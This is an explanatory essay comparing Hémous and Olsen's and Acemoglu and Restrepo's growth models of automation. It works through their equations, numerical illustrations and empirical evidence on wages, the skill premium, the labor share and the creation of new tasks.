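# Hémous and Olsen's "Rise of the Machines" and Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-based models of automation

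## What do the two models try to explain, and what do they share?

*Rise of the Machines*, by David Hémous and Morten Olsen, and *The Race Between Man and Machine*, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, each present a mathematical model of economic growth. In both models, profit-seeking innovators choose between automation, which lets machines do work that only people could do before, and creating something new for people to work on. Both pairs of economists want to know what happens to wages in the long run when the market makes that choice. Hémous and Olsen circulated their paper from 2013 and published it in 2022, and Acemoglu and Restrepo circulated theirs from 2015 and published it in 2018.

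### Rising inequality and a falling labor share

American wages have become more unequal since about 1980. Economists measure this inequality with the skill premium, the high-skill wage divided by the low-skill wage, where high skill usually means a college education. The premium rose in the last two decades of the twentieth century, even though the supply of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones also rose, as Hémous and Olsen (2021) note in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*. A larger relative supply would normally lower the premium, so the relative demand for skilled workers must have grown faster than the supply. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, also describe a notable decline in the real wages of unskilled American workers over four decades.

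The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has also fallen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put it at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a peak of 66.2 percent in late 1960. Observers disagree about when the fall began. Hémous and Olsen place it in the 1980s. The Federal Reserve official Barr, in a speech reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026), said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall only in 2001. If the fall began in 2001, it came some twenty years after the skill premium started to rise. That makes it harder to argue that both changes have a single cause, though a slow-acting cause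 is still possible.

The fall surprised economists because the division of income between labor and capital had seemed stable through two centuries of mechanization. Keynes predicted in 1930 that new technology would bring widespread unemployment, and in 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that engines had made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo recall both forecasts and point out that such predictions have often failed. They regard balanced growth as a good approximation to the American and British record over those two centuries. On a balanced growth path, output and wages grow at the same constant rate, and labor's and capital's shares of income stay constant.

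A theory of automation has to account for a long period of stability and a recent departure from it. Hémous and Olsen start with the departure. They set out to explain inequality among workers, using a model with a high-skill and a low-skill group. Acemoglu and Restrepo start with the stability, asking how labor could have kept its place in the economy while machines took over one job after another. Their main model has only one kind of worker, and they add skill groups in an extension.

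### Why the older model falls short

Labor economists had a standard account of the skill premium before either paper. It goes back to Jan Tinbergen, who in the 1970s described a race between technology, which raises the demand for skill, and education, which raises the supply. In the usual formal version, technology multiplies the productivity of a whole group of workers, as if each of them had become several. Economists call progress of this kind labor-augmenting. The skill premium is then

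w_H / w_L = (H / L)^(−1/σ) × (A_H / A_L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here w_H and w_L are the wages of high-skill and low-skill workers, H and L are their numbers, and A_H and A_L are their productivity multipliers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers replace one group with the other when relative wages change. In 1992, Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated σ to be about 1.4. At that value, a 1 percent rise in the relative number of skilled workers lowers the premium by about 0.7 percent, while a 1 percent rise in their relative productivity raises it by about 0.3 percent.

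With steady growth in A_H / A_L, the formula tracks the American college premium fairly well, but it does much worse on the level of wages. When A_H rises, skilled workers produce more, so the goods that low-skill workers make become relatively scarce and rise in price. This raises the low-skill wage too, though by less than the high-skill wage. At a σ of 1.4, a rise in A_L also raises the low-skill wage. For that wage to fall, A_L would have to fall, meaning that technology had gone backwards, which is hard to believe in decades of rapid computerization.

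Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculate that if A_L had not grown at all, A_H would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year to produce the rise in the college premium between 1963 and 1987. That would have raised total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it actually rose by 1.2 percent. The model also does not explain why production and clerical jobs, which were in the middle of the skill range, disappeared in most rich countries.

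### From skills to tasks

The alternative was to look at the tasks workers do. In this literature, a task is a piece of work needed for production that labor or machines can perform. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) built a growth model in which producers can make each input by hand or with a technology that uses less labor and more capital. They switch to the machine only if wages are high enough to justify its cost. As a result, only countries with high productivity mechanize, which widens the gap between them and other countries.

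Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked which tasks computers take over. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line was one example. They counted driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check as nonroutine, because nobody could write down the rules. In their model, computers are perfect substitutes for people in routine tasks, so the wage for a unit of routine work must equal the price of the computing power that could replace it. That wage drops as computers get cheaper, which means technical progress can lower some workers' wages. Some workers move into nonroutine tasks, which cheap computing makes more valuable.

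The three economists tested the idea on American job descriptions and employment data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that were quick to computerize shifted away from routine work, and the shift was small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. They estimated that the change in tasks could account for 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998. This evidence is correlational, and Autor and colleagues acknowledged that the ideal experiment would compare two identical closed economies, only one of which received cheap computers. They also found the same shifts within education groups and among men and women separately, which counts against the view that rising schooling or women's growing role in the workforce was the main cause.

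In 2011 Acemoglu and David Autor extended this work to an economy in which employers assign workers from several skill groups to a range of tasks, and the assignment changes with technology and wages. But none of the three models explained why technology improved. They took cheaper computers or rising productivity as given. Machines can now do many tasks once considered nonroutine, such as driving through city traffic and reading handwriting. Hémous and Olsen, and independently Acemoglu and Restrepo, built models that explain this spread of automation as the result of innovators' decisions.

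### What automation does to wages

In both models, automation lets machines do work they could not do before, rather than making all workers or all machines more productive at what they already did. Both models also include a second kind of innovation that favors labor. For Hémous and Olsen, it is horizontal innovation, the creation of new products that add to the old ones and that firms at first make without machines. For Acemoglu and Restrepo, it is the creation of new tasks. These are more complex versions of old tasks and replace them, and labor is more productive in the new versions. Their examples include the engineers, conductors and repairmen who came with the railroad, and software development, where about 70 percent of workers in 2000 held new job titles.

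Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. A machine that does a task more cheaply than a worker raises output, which raises the demand for labor in the tasks that people still perform. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. In what they call the displacement effect, workers who lost the task move into the remaining ones, which lowers the value of an additional worker there. Hémous and Olsen call these the scale effect and the substitution effect, but firms in their model buy more machines as they automate, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo define the displacement effect for a fixed stock of capital.

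The simplest case of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model shows how the balance works. Let spending divide equally over all tasks, let workers be equally productive in each, and keep the quantities of labor and capital fixed. If machines already do a fraction a of the tasks, a small increase in that fraction changes the logarithm of the wage at the rate

ln(W / R) − 1 / (1 − a)

where W is the cost of a task done by labor and R its cost when capital does it. The first term is the productivity effect and the second the displacement effect. Suppose machines do 30 percent of tasks and take over one percentage point more. Displacement then costs workers about 1.4 percent of their wage. If labor was twice as expensive as the machine, output rises by about 0.7 percent, and the wage falls by about 0.7 percent on balance. Workers gain only if labor cost more than about four times as much as the machine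 that replaced it.

Workers have the most to fear from automation that barely saves money. A machine only slightly cheaper than a person displaces that person just as fully as a far more productive one would, but it adds little to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo have elsewhere called this "so-so" automation. It can lower low-skill wages even without any technological regress.

The same reasoning removes the problem of size. In the task model, the skill premium depends on how much of their work low-skill workers lose, and they can lose a lot while productivity rises only modestly. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if automation cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent, their estimate for industrial robots, productivity growth of only 0.54 percent a year is enough to explain the premium's rise between 1963 and 1987. Actual growth was 1.2 percent a year. The calculation shows only that automation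 could have caused the rise.

### What steers innovators toward automation

Directed technical change is the theory that researchers pursue the kind of innovation that is most profitable. Acemoglu gave it its modern form in 1998, with a model in which technologies augment either high-skill or low-skill labor. In that model, better machines are worth more to an innovator if the goods they help make are expensive (the price effect) and if many workers will use them (the market-size effect). When the number of graduates grows, the two effects work in opposite directions, because the goods graduates make become cheaper but the market for the machines they use becomes larger. When σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger. An expansion of the universities can then lead to so much innovation in the machines graduates use that graduates' relative wage ends up higher than before.

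That explanation of why the supply and the price of skill rose together was ingenious, but it holds only for a narrow range of parameter values. In Hémous and Olsen's version, δ measures how little research in one sector benefits from knowledge in the other, with 1 meaning no benefit. If σ is 1.4, the premium rises with the supply of graduates on a stable growth path only when δ is between 0.6 and about 0.71. Below that range, the extra supply lowers the premium, and above it, all innovation ends up in one sector. The theory also has the older model's trouble with explaining falling wages, because its technology still augments whole groups of workers.

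In the two automation models, market size does not affect the choice between automating an existing product and inventing a new one, because both kinds of innovator sell into the same market and benefit equally from its growth. The price effect remains, but the price that matters is now the price of labor. When low-skill wages are very low, a machine that replaces workers saves little, so few firms will pay to develop it. The saving grows as wages rise. According to the University of Zurich's UBS Center's summary of Hémous's research, innovation turns toward automation as an economy develops and wages increase. His work with patent data also finds more automation innovations where low-skill wages are higher. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the incentive to automate depends on the wage relative to the cost of renting capital. Producers in Zeira's model followed much the same rule when deciding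 whether to adopt a machine, and the newer models extend it to the decision whether to invent one.

From the starting point the two models share, Hémous and Olsen conclude that growth cannot be balanced, because low-skill wages keep rising but more slowly than high-skill wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation and the creation of new tasks can advance at the same pace and leave the labor share stable. Their result depends on their assumptions about how productive labor and machines are in the new tasks.

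## Why does inequality keep rising in Hémous and Olsen's model?

In Hémous and Olsen's model, an economy makes one final good out of many products, and a single firm has a monopoly on each product. Every firm employs low-skill and high-skill workers, who do different tasks. A firm that has automated can also use machines for the low-skill tasks. In the survey by Hémous and Olsen, the output of one product is

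y = [l^((ε−1)/ε) + α × x^((ε−1)/ε)]^(εβ/(ε−1)) × h^(1−β)

where l is the number of low-skill workers, h the number of high-skill workers and x the number of machines. The switch α is 0 before the firm automates and 1 afterwards. With α at 0 the machines drop out, and the formula shrinks to l^β × h^(1−β). The share β is the weight of the low-skill tasks in production, and ε measures how easily machines replace people in those tasks. A further parameter, σ, describes how readily buyers switch from one product to another. (The same letter stood for substitution between skill groups in the older model.)

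The worked figures below use σ = 3, ε = 3 and β = 0.5. They are illustrations, not estimates for any real economy.

A machine always costs one unit of the final good. Wages are measured in the same units, so a low-skill wage of 1 means a worker costs as much as a machine. Automation technology improves only by making machines usable in more products.

The scale and substitution effects also operate within a single firm. Hémous and Olsen assume that β(σ−1) is smaller than ε−1, so the substitution effect is stronger there and a firm that automates employs fewer low-skill workers. In the illustration, a firm that automates when the low-skill wage is 1 increases its sales revenue by 41 percent and cuts its low-skill workforce by 29 percent.

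### New products dilute automation

The state of technology consists of the number of products, N, and the share of them that firms have automated, G. High-skill workers do the research that changes both. Some invent products, and because they build on what already exists, a constant number of inventors makes N grow at a constant percentage rate. Others work for firms that have not yet automated and try to develop machines for the low-skill tasks.

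Because new products start out non-automated, the automated share changes according to

change in G = λ × (1 − G) − g × G

where λ is the rate at which non-automated firms succeed in automating and g is the growth rate of N. Suppose that firms have automated 20 of 100 products. If inventors add five more, the automated share drops to 19 percent, although no firm has given up its machines. One of the other firms would have to automate to restore the 20 percent. Hémous and Olsen compare this to a capital stock, which investment builds up and depreciation wears down. Automation of existing products is the investment, and the arrival of new products is the depreciation.

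If the success rate of automation, λ, and the growth rate of products, g, are constant, the share of products that are automated, G, settles at λ/(λ + g). For example, if λ is 3 percent a year and g is 2 percent, G settles at 60 percent. The share cannot reach 100 percent as long as new products keep arriving and automating them takes time.

The success rate λ depends on how much research firms pay for. Extra research brings diminishing returns, and a parameter κ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they diminish. Hémous and Olsen also allow for learning from others, so automation is easier in an economy that has already automated a lot.

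### Automation pays only when wages are high

A firm weighs the extra profit from automating against the cost of the high-skill researchers it needs. The ratio of the two is approximately proportional to

[1 − (1 + w^(ε−1))^(−μ)] / [G + (1 − G) × (1 + w^(ε−1))^(−μ)]

where w is the low-skill wage and μ stands for β(σ−1)/(ε−1), which is 0.5 in the illustration. The term (1 + w^(ε−1))^(−μ) is the profit of a non-automated firm divided by that of an automated one. The numerator is thus the profit advantage of automation. The denominator is the average profit in the economy, which appears because researchers' pay rises in step with it.

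With G at 0.2, the formula gives these values:

| Low-skill wage | Non-automated firm's profit, relative to an automated firm's | Incentive to automate | Share of spending on non-automated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.005 | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 0.38 | 74% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.2 | 28% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.8 | 4% |

The incentive to automate is more than 600 times as strong at a wage of 10 as at a wage of 0.1. After that it levels off, because it cannot exceed 1/G, which is 5 here. By then nearly all profits come from automated firms, and researchers' pay has caught up with the gains from automating. A higher G lowers this limit, which would be 2 if firms had automated half of all products.

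### The three phases

Setty (2018), in *The Rise of the Machines*, a set of slides discussing the paper, divides the model economy's history into three phases.

In the first phase, both wages are low and few firms automate. The economy grows almost entirely through new products, which raise the demand for both kinds of worker equally, so growth is nearly balanced and the skill premium is stable. In the illustration, if the number of products grows by 2 percent a year, both wages grow by about 1 percent.

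This growth ends the first phase. Once low-skill wages have risen far enough, firms start to pay for automation research, even without a change in policy or a scientific breakthrough. In the second phase, G and the skill premium rise and the labor share falls. Hémous and Olsen place the United States since the 1980s in this phase.

High-skill wages always rise with G. In Hémous and Olsen's account, more automation raises the low-skill wage while G is low and reduces it once G is higher, but this pattern depends on the parameters. With the illustrative values, their equations give a lower low-skill wage at every level of G, as long as the numbers of products and production workers stay the same. If the low-skill wage starts at 1 and firms automate a fifth of all products, it falls by about 3 percent, while the high-skill wage rises by about 11 percent.

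New products can make up for the loss. In this example, 6 percent more products would bring the low-skill wage back to 1 and leave the high-skill wage 15 percent above its starting point. Whether low-skill wages fall during the second phase therefore depends on how fast inventors create products compared with how fast firms automate them.

In the third phase, the incentive to automate stops growing, and new products lower the automated share, G, as quickly as automation raises it, so G becomes constant. All wages grow, but the skill premium keeps rising.

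### Why a constant automated share does not stop the divergence

The premium keeps rising after G levels off because machines stay at the same price while wages go up. A non-automated firm has to pay the higher low-skill wage for all its low-skill tasks, whereas an automated firm can use more machines. The automated firm's product becomes relatively cheaper, and buyers switch to it. The last column of the table shows that the share of spending on non-automated products falls from 80 to 4 percent as the wage goes from 0.1 to 100, even though they remain 80 percent of all products. Nearly all low-skill workers end up making these non-automated products. High-skill workers are essential to both kinds of firm, so they gain from the sales of the automated ones.

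Hémous and Olsen's equation for the relative demand for labor gives the exact rate of divergence. If H is the number of high-skill workers in production and L the number of low-skill workers, then

(w_H × H) / (w_L × L) = ((1 − β)/β) × [G(1 + w_L^(ε−1))^μ + 1 − G] / [G(1 + w_L^(ε−1))^(μ−1) + 1 − G]

As w_L becomes very large, the numerator of the last fraction grows in proportion to w_L^(β(σ−1)). The wage term in the denominator approaches zero because μ is below 1, leaving only the constant 1 − G. With H and L fixed, the skill premium must therefore also grow in proportion to w_L^(β(σ−1)), which means high-skill wages grow 1 + β(σ−1) times as fast as low-skill wages.

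In the illustration this factor is 2. If the number of products grows by 2 percent a year, high-skill wages grow by 2 percent and low-skill wages by 1 percent. After seventy years, high-skill wages have quadrupled and low-skill wages have doubled. With the numbers chosen here, low-skill wages happen to grow exactly as fast as in the first phase, so the whole increase in growth goes to high-skill workers. With other values, they can grow faster or more slowly than they did before automation, but they always grow, and always more slowly than high-skill wages.

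The share of national income that goes to low-skill workers tends to zero because their wages grow more slowly than output, but the labor share as a whole does not. In the illustration, a third of each firm's revenue is profit and two thirds cover the cost of production. Before automation, all of that two thirds goes to workers. In the long run, a third of revenue goes to machines and a third to high-skill production workers. GDP is output minus the machines used up in production, so it equals two thirds of revenue. Production workers' share of GDP therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and stays there. These figures exclude researchers, who are paid out of profits.

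Hémous and Olsen show that low-skill wages must grow more slowly than high-skill wages on any path where the number of products grows without limit and the automated share settles above zero. This result does not depend on how innovators behave, though their profit motive explains when inequality begins to rise. A policy that made automation research more expensive could delay the rise and leave the skill premium lower at any given date, but the premium would keep growing as long as firms automated some constant fraction of products.

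### Evidence from American data and from patents

Hémous and Olsen compare their model with US data using an extended version in which machines are durable capital. The incentive to automate then depends on the low-skill wage relative to the cost of capital. They report that this version can reproduce how the skill premium, the labor share, automation and productivity growth changed in the United States from 1963 to 2012. Its main attraction is that it does this without outside shocks to the direction of innovation.

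The model's fit with history is weaker support than it may seem, because the model is flexible enough to match many different histories. Setty points out that low-skill wages may rise or fall in the second phase, and that how the labor share behaves depends on technological assumptions. In his view, the model's clear prediction is about the third phase, for which there are no data yet.

A more direct test is to ask whether higher low-skill wages cause more automation research. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) did this with machinery patents in *Induced Automation Innovation*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025. They first searched the text of about 268,000 European patent applications for words such as "robot" and "numerical control". They then counted every patent in a technical category as automation if these words were especially common in that category. This let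 them classify patents worldwide, including those whose text they did not have.

The harder problem was to separate the effect of wages on innovation from the effect of innovation on wages. The makers of automation equipment sell it in many countries, so they care about the wages their customers pay. Hémous and colleagues estimated these for 3,236 firms by averaging wages across 41 countries, weighting each country by the firm's patents there before 1995 as a sign of where it did business. Two German machine makers could then face different changes in customers' wages because one sold more in Italy and the other more in the United States. Comparing firms from the same country removes the influence of events at home, such as a tax reform.

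The study covers patents from 1997 to 2011. A 1 percent rise in customers' low-skill wages led to 2 to 5 percent more automation patents, and the higher figures came from estimates that used only foreign wages. A general boom in demand for machinery should have raised the same firms' other machinery patents too, but those showed no consistent response.

Higher wages for customers' high-skill workers reduced automation patents by a similar percentage. Hémous and colleagues explain this by the need for skilled people to program, operate and maintain the machines. In the growth model, automation slows for a different reason, which is that rising pay for researchers makes it more expensive.

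Hémous and colleagues also looked at Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, which made low-skill labor cheaper, partly by cutting long-term unemployment benefits and social contributions for low-paid jobs. They left out German firms, which the reforms could have affected in other ways. Among foreign firms, those with more business in Germany had been slightly increasing their automation patents before the reforms. From 2005 to 2009 they fell behind firms with less German business, both in automation patents and in the ratio of automation patents to other machinery patents. The effect faded from 2010. Hémous and colleagues suggest that the reforms may have changed the direction of innovation only temporarily, or that the recession disturbed the pattern.

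Independent work on American factories also finds that wages affect automation. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) compared similar firms on either side of state borders and found that a 10 percent higher minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8 percent. This finding concerns purchases of existing machines, which end once every firm has them, whereas the growth model is about the invention of new machines, which can lead to further inventions.

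The studies give good support to the link from low-skill wages to automation, but the link from automation back to income shares is less certain. Hémous and colleagues found that American industries using more automation-intensive machinery had larger declines in the labor share between 1980 and 1998, but this is a correlation. Hémous later studied Danish firms. According to *Automation and Income Distribution*, the European Commission's CORDIS page on his project, trade plays a major role in the fall of the Danish labor share, because firms that pay workers a small share of their income have grown by exporting. The research does not rule out automation as another cause.

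### Will the third phase arrive?

The long-run result assumes that the automated share eventually settles down. Setty doubts that anyone can say when this will happen, and notes that the third phase could come very late. The timing depends on κ, the parameter for diminishing returns to automation research. If κ is 0.5, the rate of automation rises roughly in proportion to the incentive to automate, but if κ is 0.8, it rises with roughly the fourth power of that incentive.

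Setty also questions whether it will come at all. In the model, the cost of automating is tied to high-skill wages, which eventually holds automation back. He asks what would happen if automation led to more automation. If machines did part of the research, firms could automate faster and faster without paying for more researchers. The success rate λ could then rise without limit, and λ/(λ + g) would approach 100 percent. The second phase would continue, as Setty puts it, until there were no low-skill jobs left. Hémous and Olsen acknowledge in their survey that growth would become explosive if machines could take over any of the research tasks.

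Setty also doubts the model's treatment of new occupations. In the model, a new product gives low-skill workers more of the same kind of work, which firms can later automate too. He shows a McKinsey Global Institute chart in which agriculture's share of American employment falls by 55.9 percentage points between 1850 and 2015, while trade, education, health care and other sectors absorb the workers. If new low-skill occupations keep appearing, Setty expects polarization of employment and wages rather than a steadily widening gap between two groups.

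## When does Acemoglu and Restrepo's model give balanced growth?

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new kinds of work keep arriving. The economy combines many tasks, ranked by complexity, into one final good. At any time, the tasks in use run from N − 1 to N on that scale, so the range always has a length of 1. When innovators add a more complex task, the simplest one drops out.

Machines can do the tasks up to the automation frontier, I, and only people can do the tasks above it. Automation raises I, and the creation of new tasks raises N. The distance between them, n = N − I, is labor's share of tasks. Machines take over the simpler tasks because they are equally productive in every task they can do, while workers are more productive in complex tasks than in simple ones.

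The effect on incomes is easiest to see if buyers spend the same amount on every task. Output is then proportional to

K^(1−n) × L^n

where K is capital and L is labor, and the labor share equals n. Suppose the range runs from 9 to 10 and machines do the tasks up to 9.40. People do the remaining 0.60 and receive 60 percent of income. If innovators automate another 0.05, the frontier moves to 9.45 and the labor share falls to 55 percent. If they then create 0.05 of new tasks, the range runs from 9.05 to 10.05, and people do everything above 9.45, which is 0.60 again. The labor share recovers because the tasks that dropped out at the bottom were ones that machines did.

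### Balance at a given pace of innovation

Acemoglu and Restrepo first take the pace of both kinds of innovation as given. Balanced growth then requires labor productivity to rise exponentially across tasks, so that a worker's productivity in task i is γ(i) = e^(Ai), where A sets how steeply productivity rises with complexity. Automation and new tasks also have to advance at the same speed, Δ, so that n stays constant.

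The economy then grows at the rate A × Δ. If A is 1 and Δ is 0.02 a year, growth is 2 percent a year and the whole range of tasks is replaced every fifty years. If n is 0.60, people do each new task for thirty years, then machines do it for twenty, and then it drops out of use. Automation never stops on this path, but workers move up the scale as fast as machines do. The net effect is labor-augmenting progress, which is why income shares can stay constant.

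Balanced growth also depends on the discount rate, ρ, which measures how impatient households are. Patient households save more, so capital becomes plentiful and cheap. In the long run, the rental rate of capital is

R = ρ + δ + θg

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out, g is the growth rate, and θ measures how much households dislike uneven consumption over time. With a discount rate of 3 percent, depreciation of 5 percent, growth of 2 percent and θ at 1, capital has to earn 10 percent a year. If a fully automated economy would yield 12 percent on its capital, it could keep growing through saving alone, without any workers. If it would yield only 9 percent, it could not. At very high discount rates, capital is so expensive that people do every task. Balanced growth with both people and machines is possible between these extremes, although at moderately low discount rates the economy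 can also end up fully automated if machines are already able to do everything.

The two innovations must keep pace, with one exception. If automation technology is far ahead and capital is fairly expensive, firms leave some of the technology unused because people are cheaper in the tasks it would automate. Further automation technology then has no effect on wages or the labor share.

Saving also changes how automation affects wages. In the earlier example with a fixed stock of capital, the wage fell by about 0.7 percent when machines took over another 1 percent of all tasks. But automation raises the return on capital, so households save more until the rental rate is back at its old level. The whole productivity gain then goes to labor, and the wage ends up about 1 percent above where it started. The labor share still drops from 70 to 69 percent. If the machines barely reduce costs, wages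 fall at first and later return roughly to their starting point.

### Why automation slows itself

In the full model, a fixed number of scientists choose between automating tasks and creating new ones, depending on which pays better, and their choices set the pace of each. An innovator earns money by selling the technology for a task, but has to compensate the owner of the technology it replaces. Automating a task is therefore valuable only to the extent that a machine is cheaper than a worker there, and creating a task to the extent that a worker in the new task is cheaper than a machine.

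The table illustrates the long-run equations, assuming equal spending on all tasks, A = 1, and a rental rate 8 percent above what capital would earn in a fully automated economy. It also assumes that an innovator's profit is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost of labor or capital in the task. Labor costs are relative to the cost of a machine, and the last two columns use the same arbitrary unit.

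| Labor's share of tasks, n | Labor cost in the next task to automate | Labor cost in the newest task | Value of automating a task | Value of creating a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.35 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

As machines take over more tasks, the next task to be automated is more complex, and workers are more productive in it. The long-run wage also rises, but by less than their productivity does, so labor becomes cheaper in the next task to be automated. When n has fallen to 0.40, labor costs no more than a machine in that task, and innovators gain nothing by automating it.

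Suppose a scientist can automate three tasks in the time it takes to create one. When n is 0.60, automating a task is worth 0.08 and creating one is worth 0.24, so both activities pay equally well. A quarter of the scientists work on automation and the rest on new tasks, so both advance at the same speed. If n falls to 0.50, automating three tasks is worth about 0.13, while creating one is worth 0.23. Scientists then move from automation to creating new tasks until n returns to 0.60.

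In the abstract of the published article, Acemoglu and Restrepo write that automation encourages the creation of new tasks. In the long-run equations, this is true only in relative terms. Automation raises wages, which makes new tasks slightly less valuable, as the last column of the table shows. Scientists switch to creating new tasks because the value of further automation falls much faster.

This balance does not always exist. If capital is cheap enough for a fully automated economy to sustain its own growth, the economy can settle on a path where machines do everything, an outcome Acemoglu and Restrepo compare to Leontief's horses. When capital is more expensive, the result depends on how productive scientists are at automation relative to creating tasks. If they are productive enough at automation, there is a single balanced path, and the economy returns to it after a small disturbance.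 If they are much less productive at it, nobody automates and people do all the work. In between, several balanced paths can exist, each with a different labor share, and a temporary disturbance may have permanent effects.

The result also requires that growth not be too fast. If innovators expect wages to rise quickly, they expect labor in new tasks to become expensive soon, which discourages them from creating those tasks.

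### Temporary and permanent surges in automation

A chance run of inventions can let automation temporarily outpace the creation of new tasks. On the single balanced growth path, scientists then create more tasks, and the labor share and employment return to their earlier levels.

If automation becomes permanently easier, the same market forces stop the labor share's decline but do not reverse it. In the illustration, suppose scientists become able to automate about five tasks, rather than three, in the time it takes to create one. Automating and creating tasks are then equally profitable at an n of 0.50, so the labor share settles at 50 percent instead of 60. Productivity growth may also slow during the adjustment, because scientists who move into automation stop creating tasks, which might have raised output by more.

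The model therefore does not imply that the labor share must recover after every wave of automation. A large rise in productivity or a fall in the discount rate could even move the economy to full automation. In a research brief for a wider audience, Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the balancing force is not guaranteed to be powerful enough.

There may also be too much automation even when the labor share is stable. Firms compare the cost of a machine with the wage. If problems in the labor market keep wages above the value workers place on their time, people who lose their jobs are worse off, and firms ignore that loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation can then reduce welfare even though it raises output. New tasks have the opposite effect because they create jobs for people who want to work more at the going wage.

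### What if innovators pay no compensation?

The balancing force depends heavily on the assumption that innovators compensate the owners of the technologies they replace. Growth models more commonly assume no compensation, and in most real markets inventors owe nothing to the makers of products they make obsolete.

Without compensation, an innovator cares about the total revenue from a task, and therefore how long it lasts, rather than the improvement over the old technology. More automation makes further automation more attractive because revenue then lasts longer for newly automated tasks and ends sooner for new tasks. If the range of tasks turns over every fifty years and n is 0.60, a newly automated task earns money for twenty years before it drops out of use, while a new task earns money for thirty years before someone automates it. If more automation lowers n to 0.50, each earns money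 for twenty-five years.

Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that if automation is equally difficult at every n, no balanced path with both people and machines is stable. The economy drifts toward full automation or none. They can restore stability by assuming tasks are harder to automate the closer they are to the newest ones. This is plausible, since people may need years of experience with a task before anyone can describe it well enough to mechanize it. But automation then slows both because labor costs fall and because automating tasks gets harder.

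The model also assumes, for simplicity, that machines always take over the simplest tasks first. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that balanced growth is harder to obtain if machines take over tasks in the middle of the range instead.

### Can low-skill workers keep up?

The basic model treats all workers as alike, but an extension has two skill groups. Machines do the simplest tasks, low-skill workers do the middle ones, and high-skill workers do the most complex. Automation takes work from low-skill workers, while new tasks at first go to high-skill workers, so both raise the skill premium in the short run.

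New tasks can help low-skill workers later through standardization, which makes a task easier for them as it gets older. The productivities of the two groups in task i are

γ_H(i) = e^(A_H × i) and γ_L(i) = e^(ξ × A_H × i) × Γ

where A_H sets how steeply high-skill productivity rises with complexity, and Γ starts low when a task is new and approaches 1 as it ages. The parameter ξ, which is at most 1, determines how far low-skill workers eventually catch up. If ξ is 1, they become as productive as high-skill workers in tasks that have been around long enough. If ξ is below 1, they never do, and the remaining gap is larger in more complex tasks.

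When ξ equals 1, the skill premium settles at a constant level. A permanent increase in new tasks raises the premium in the short run but lowers it in the long run, because low-skill workers end up with a wider range of tasks. A permanent increase in automation raises it in both the short and the long run. When ξ is below 1, the premium grows without limit and the share of tasks that low-skill workers do shrinks to zero. High-skill workers and machines still do constant shares of the tasks, so machines don't displace labor as a whole even though inequality among workers keeps growing.

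A stable premium thus requires ξ to be exactly 1, but a value slightly below 1 may make little difference for a long time. Suppose high-skill productivity in the newest tasks grows by 2 percent a year. Over about seventy years, the relative productivity of low-skill workers in fully standardized tasks halves if ξ is 0.5, but falls by only 7 percent if ξ is 0.95.

Acemoglu and Restrepo derive these results by taking the pace of automation and the pace of new task creation as given. They do not show that scientists' choices would keep the two in balance once there are two skill groups.

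### Evidence on new work

Acemoglu and Restrepo support their account of new tasks with Jeffrey Lin's data on job titles. Between 1980 and 2015, employment grew 0.41 percent a year faster in occupations where the share of new titles in 1980 was 10 percentage points higher. They calculate that this extra growth accounts for about 60 percent of the roughly 50 million jobs the United States added. This correlation may not be causal, because an occupation that is already expanding may both acquire new titles and keep growing for other reasons.

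New titles are also an imprecise measure of how many people do new work. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, researchers using the older method count 5 percent of its workers as doing new work. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) instead matched the job descriptions that individual workers gave in census surveys to the Census Bureau's list of titles. They found that 18.3 percent of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, compared with about a third under the older method.

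They also found that new work goes disproportionately to young and educated people. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to do new work, after adjusting for occupation, industry, place and other characteristics. This supports the assumption that high-skill workers have an advantage in new tasks.

The kind of new work has also changed. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had production, clerical or administrative jobs, which paid middling wages, while in 2011–2023 a similar share had professional or managerial jobs. Workers without four years of college now find more of their new work in health and personal services than in production and clerical jobs. These service jobs tend to be less specialized and worse paid, according to the Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary from MIT.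 New tasks may therefore sustain the labor share while helping low-skill workers much less than they once did.

It is harder to test whether innovators create new work in response to incentives. Autor and colleagues looked at counties where the US government financed large factories during the Second World War. By 1950, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in similar counties, with no such difference in 1940. This is good evidence that demand can generate new work, but the demand came from government spending. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the incentive to create new work comes from automation's effect on labor costs.

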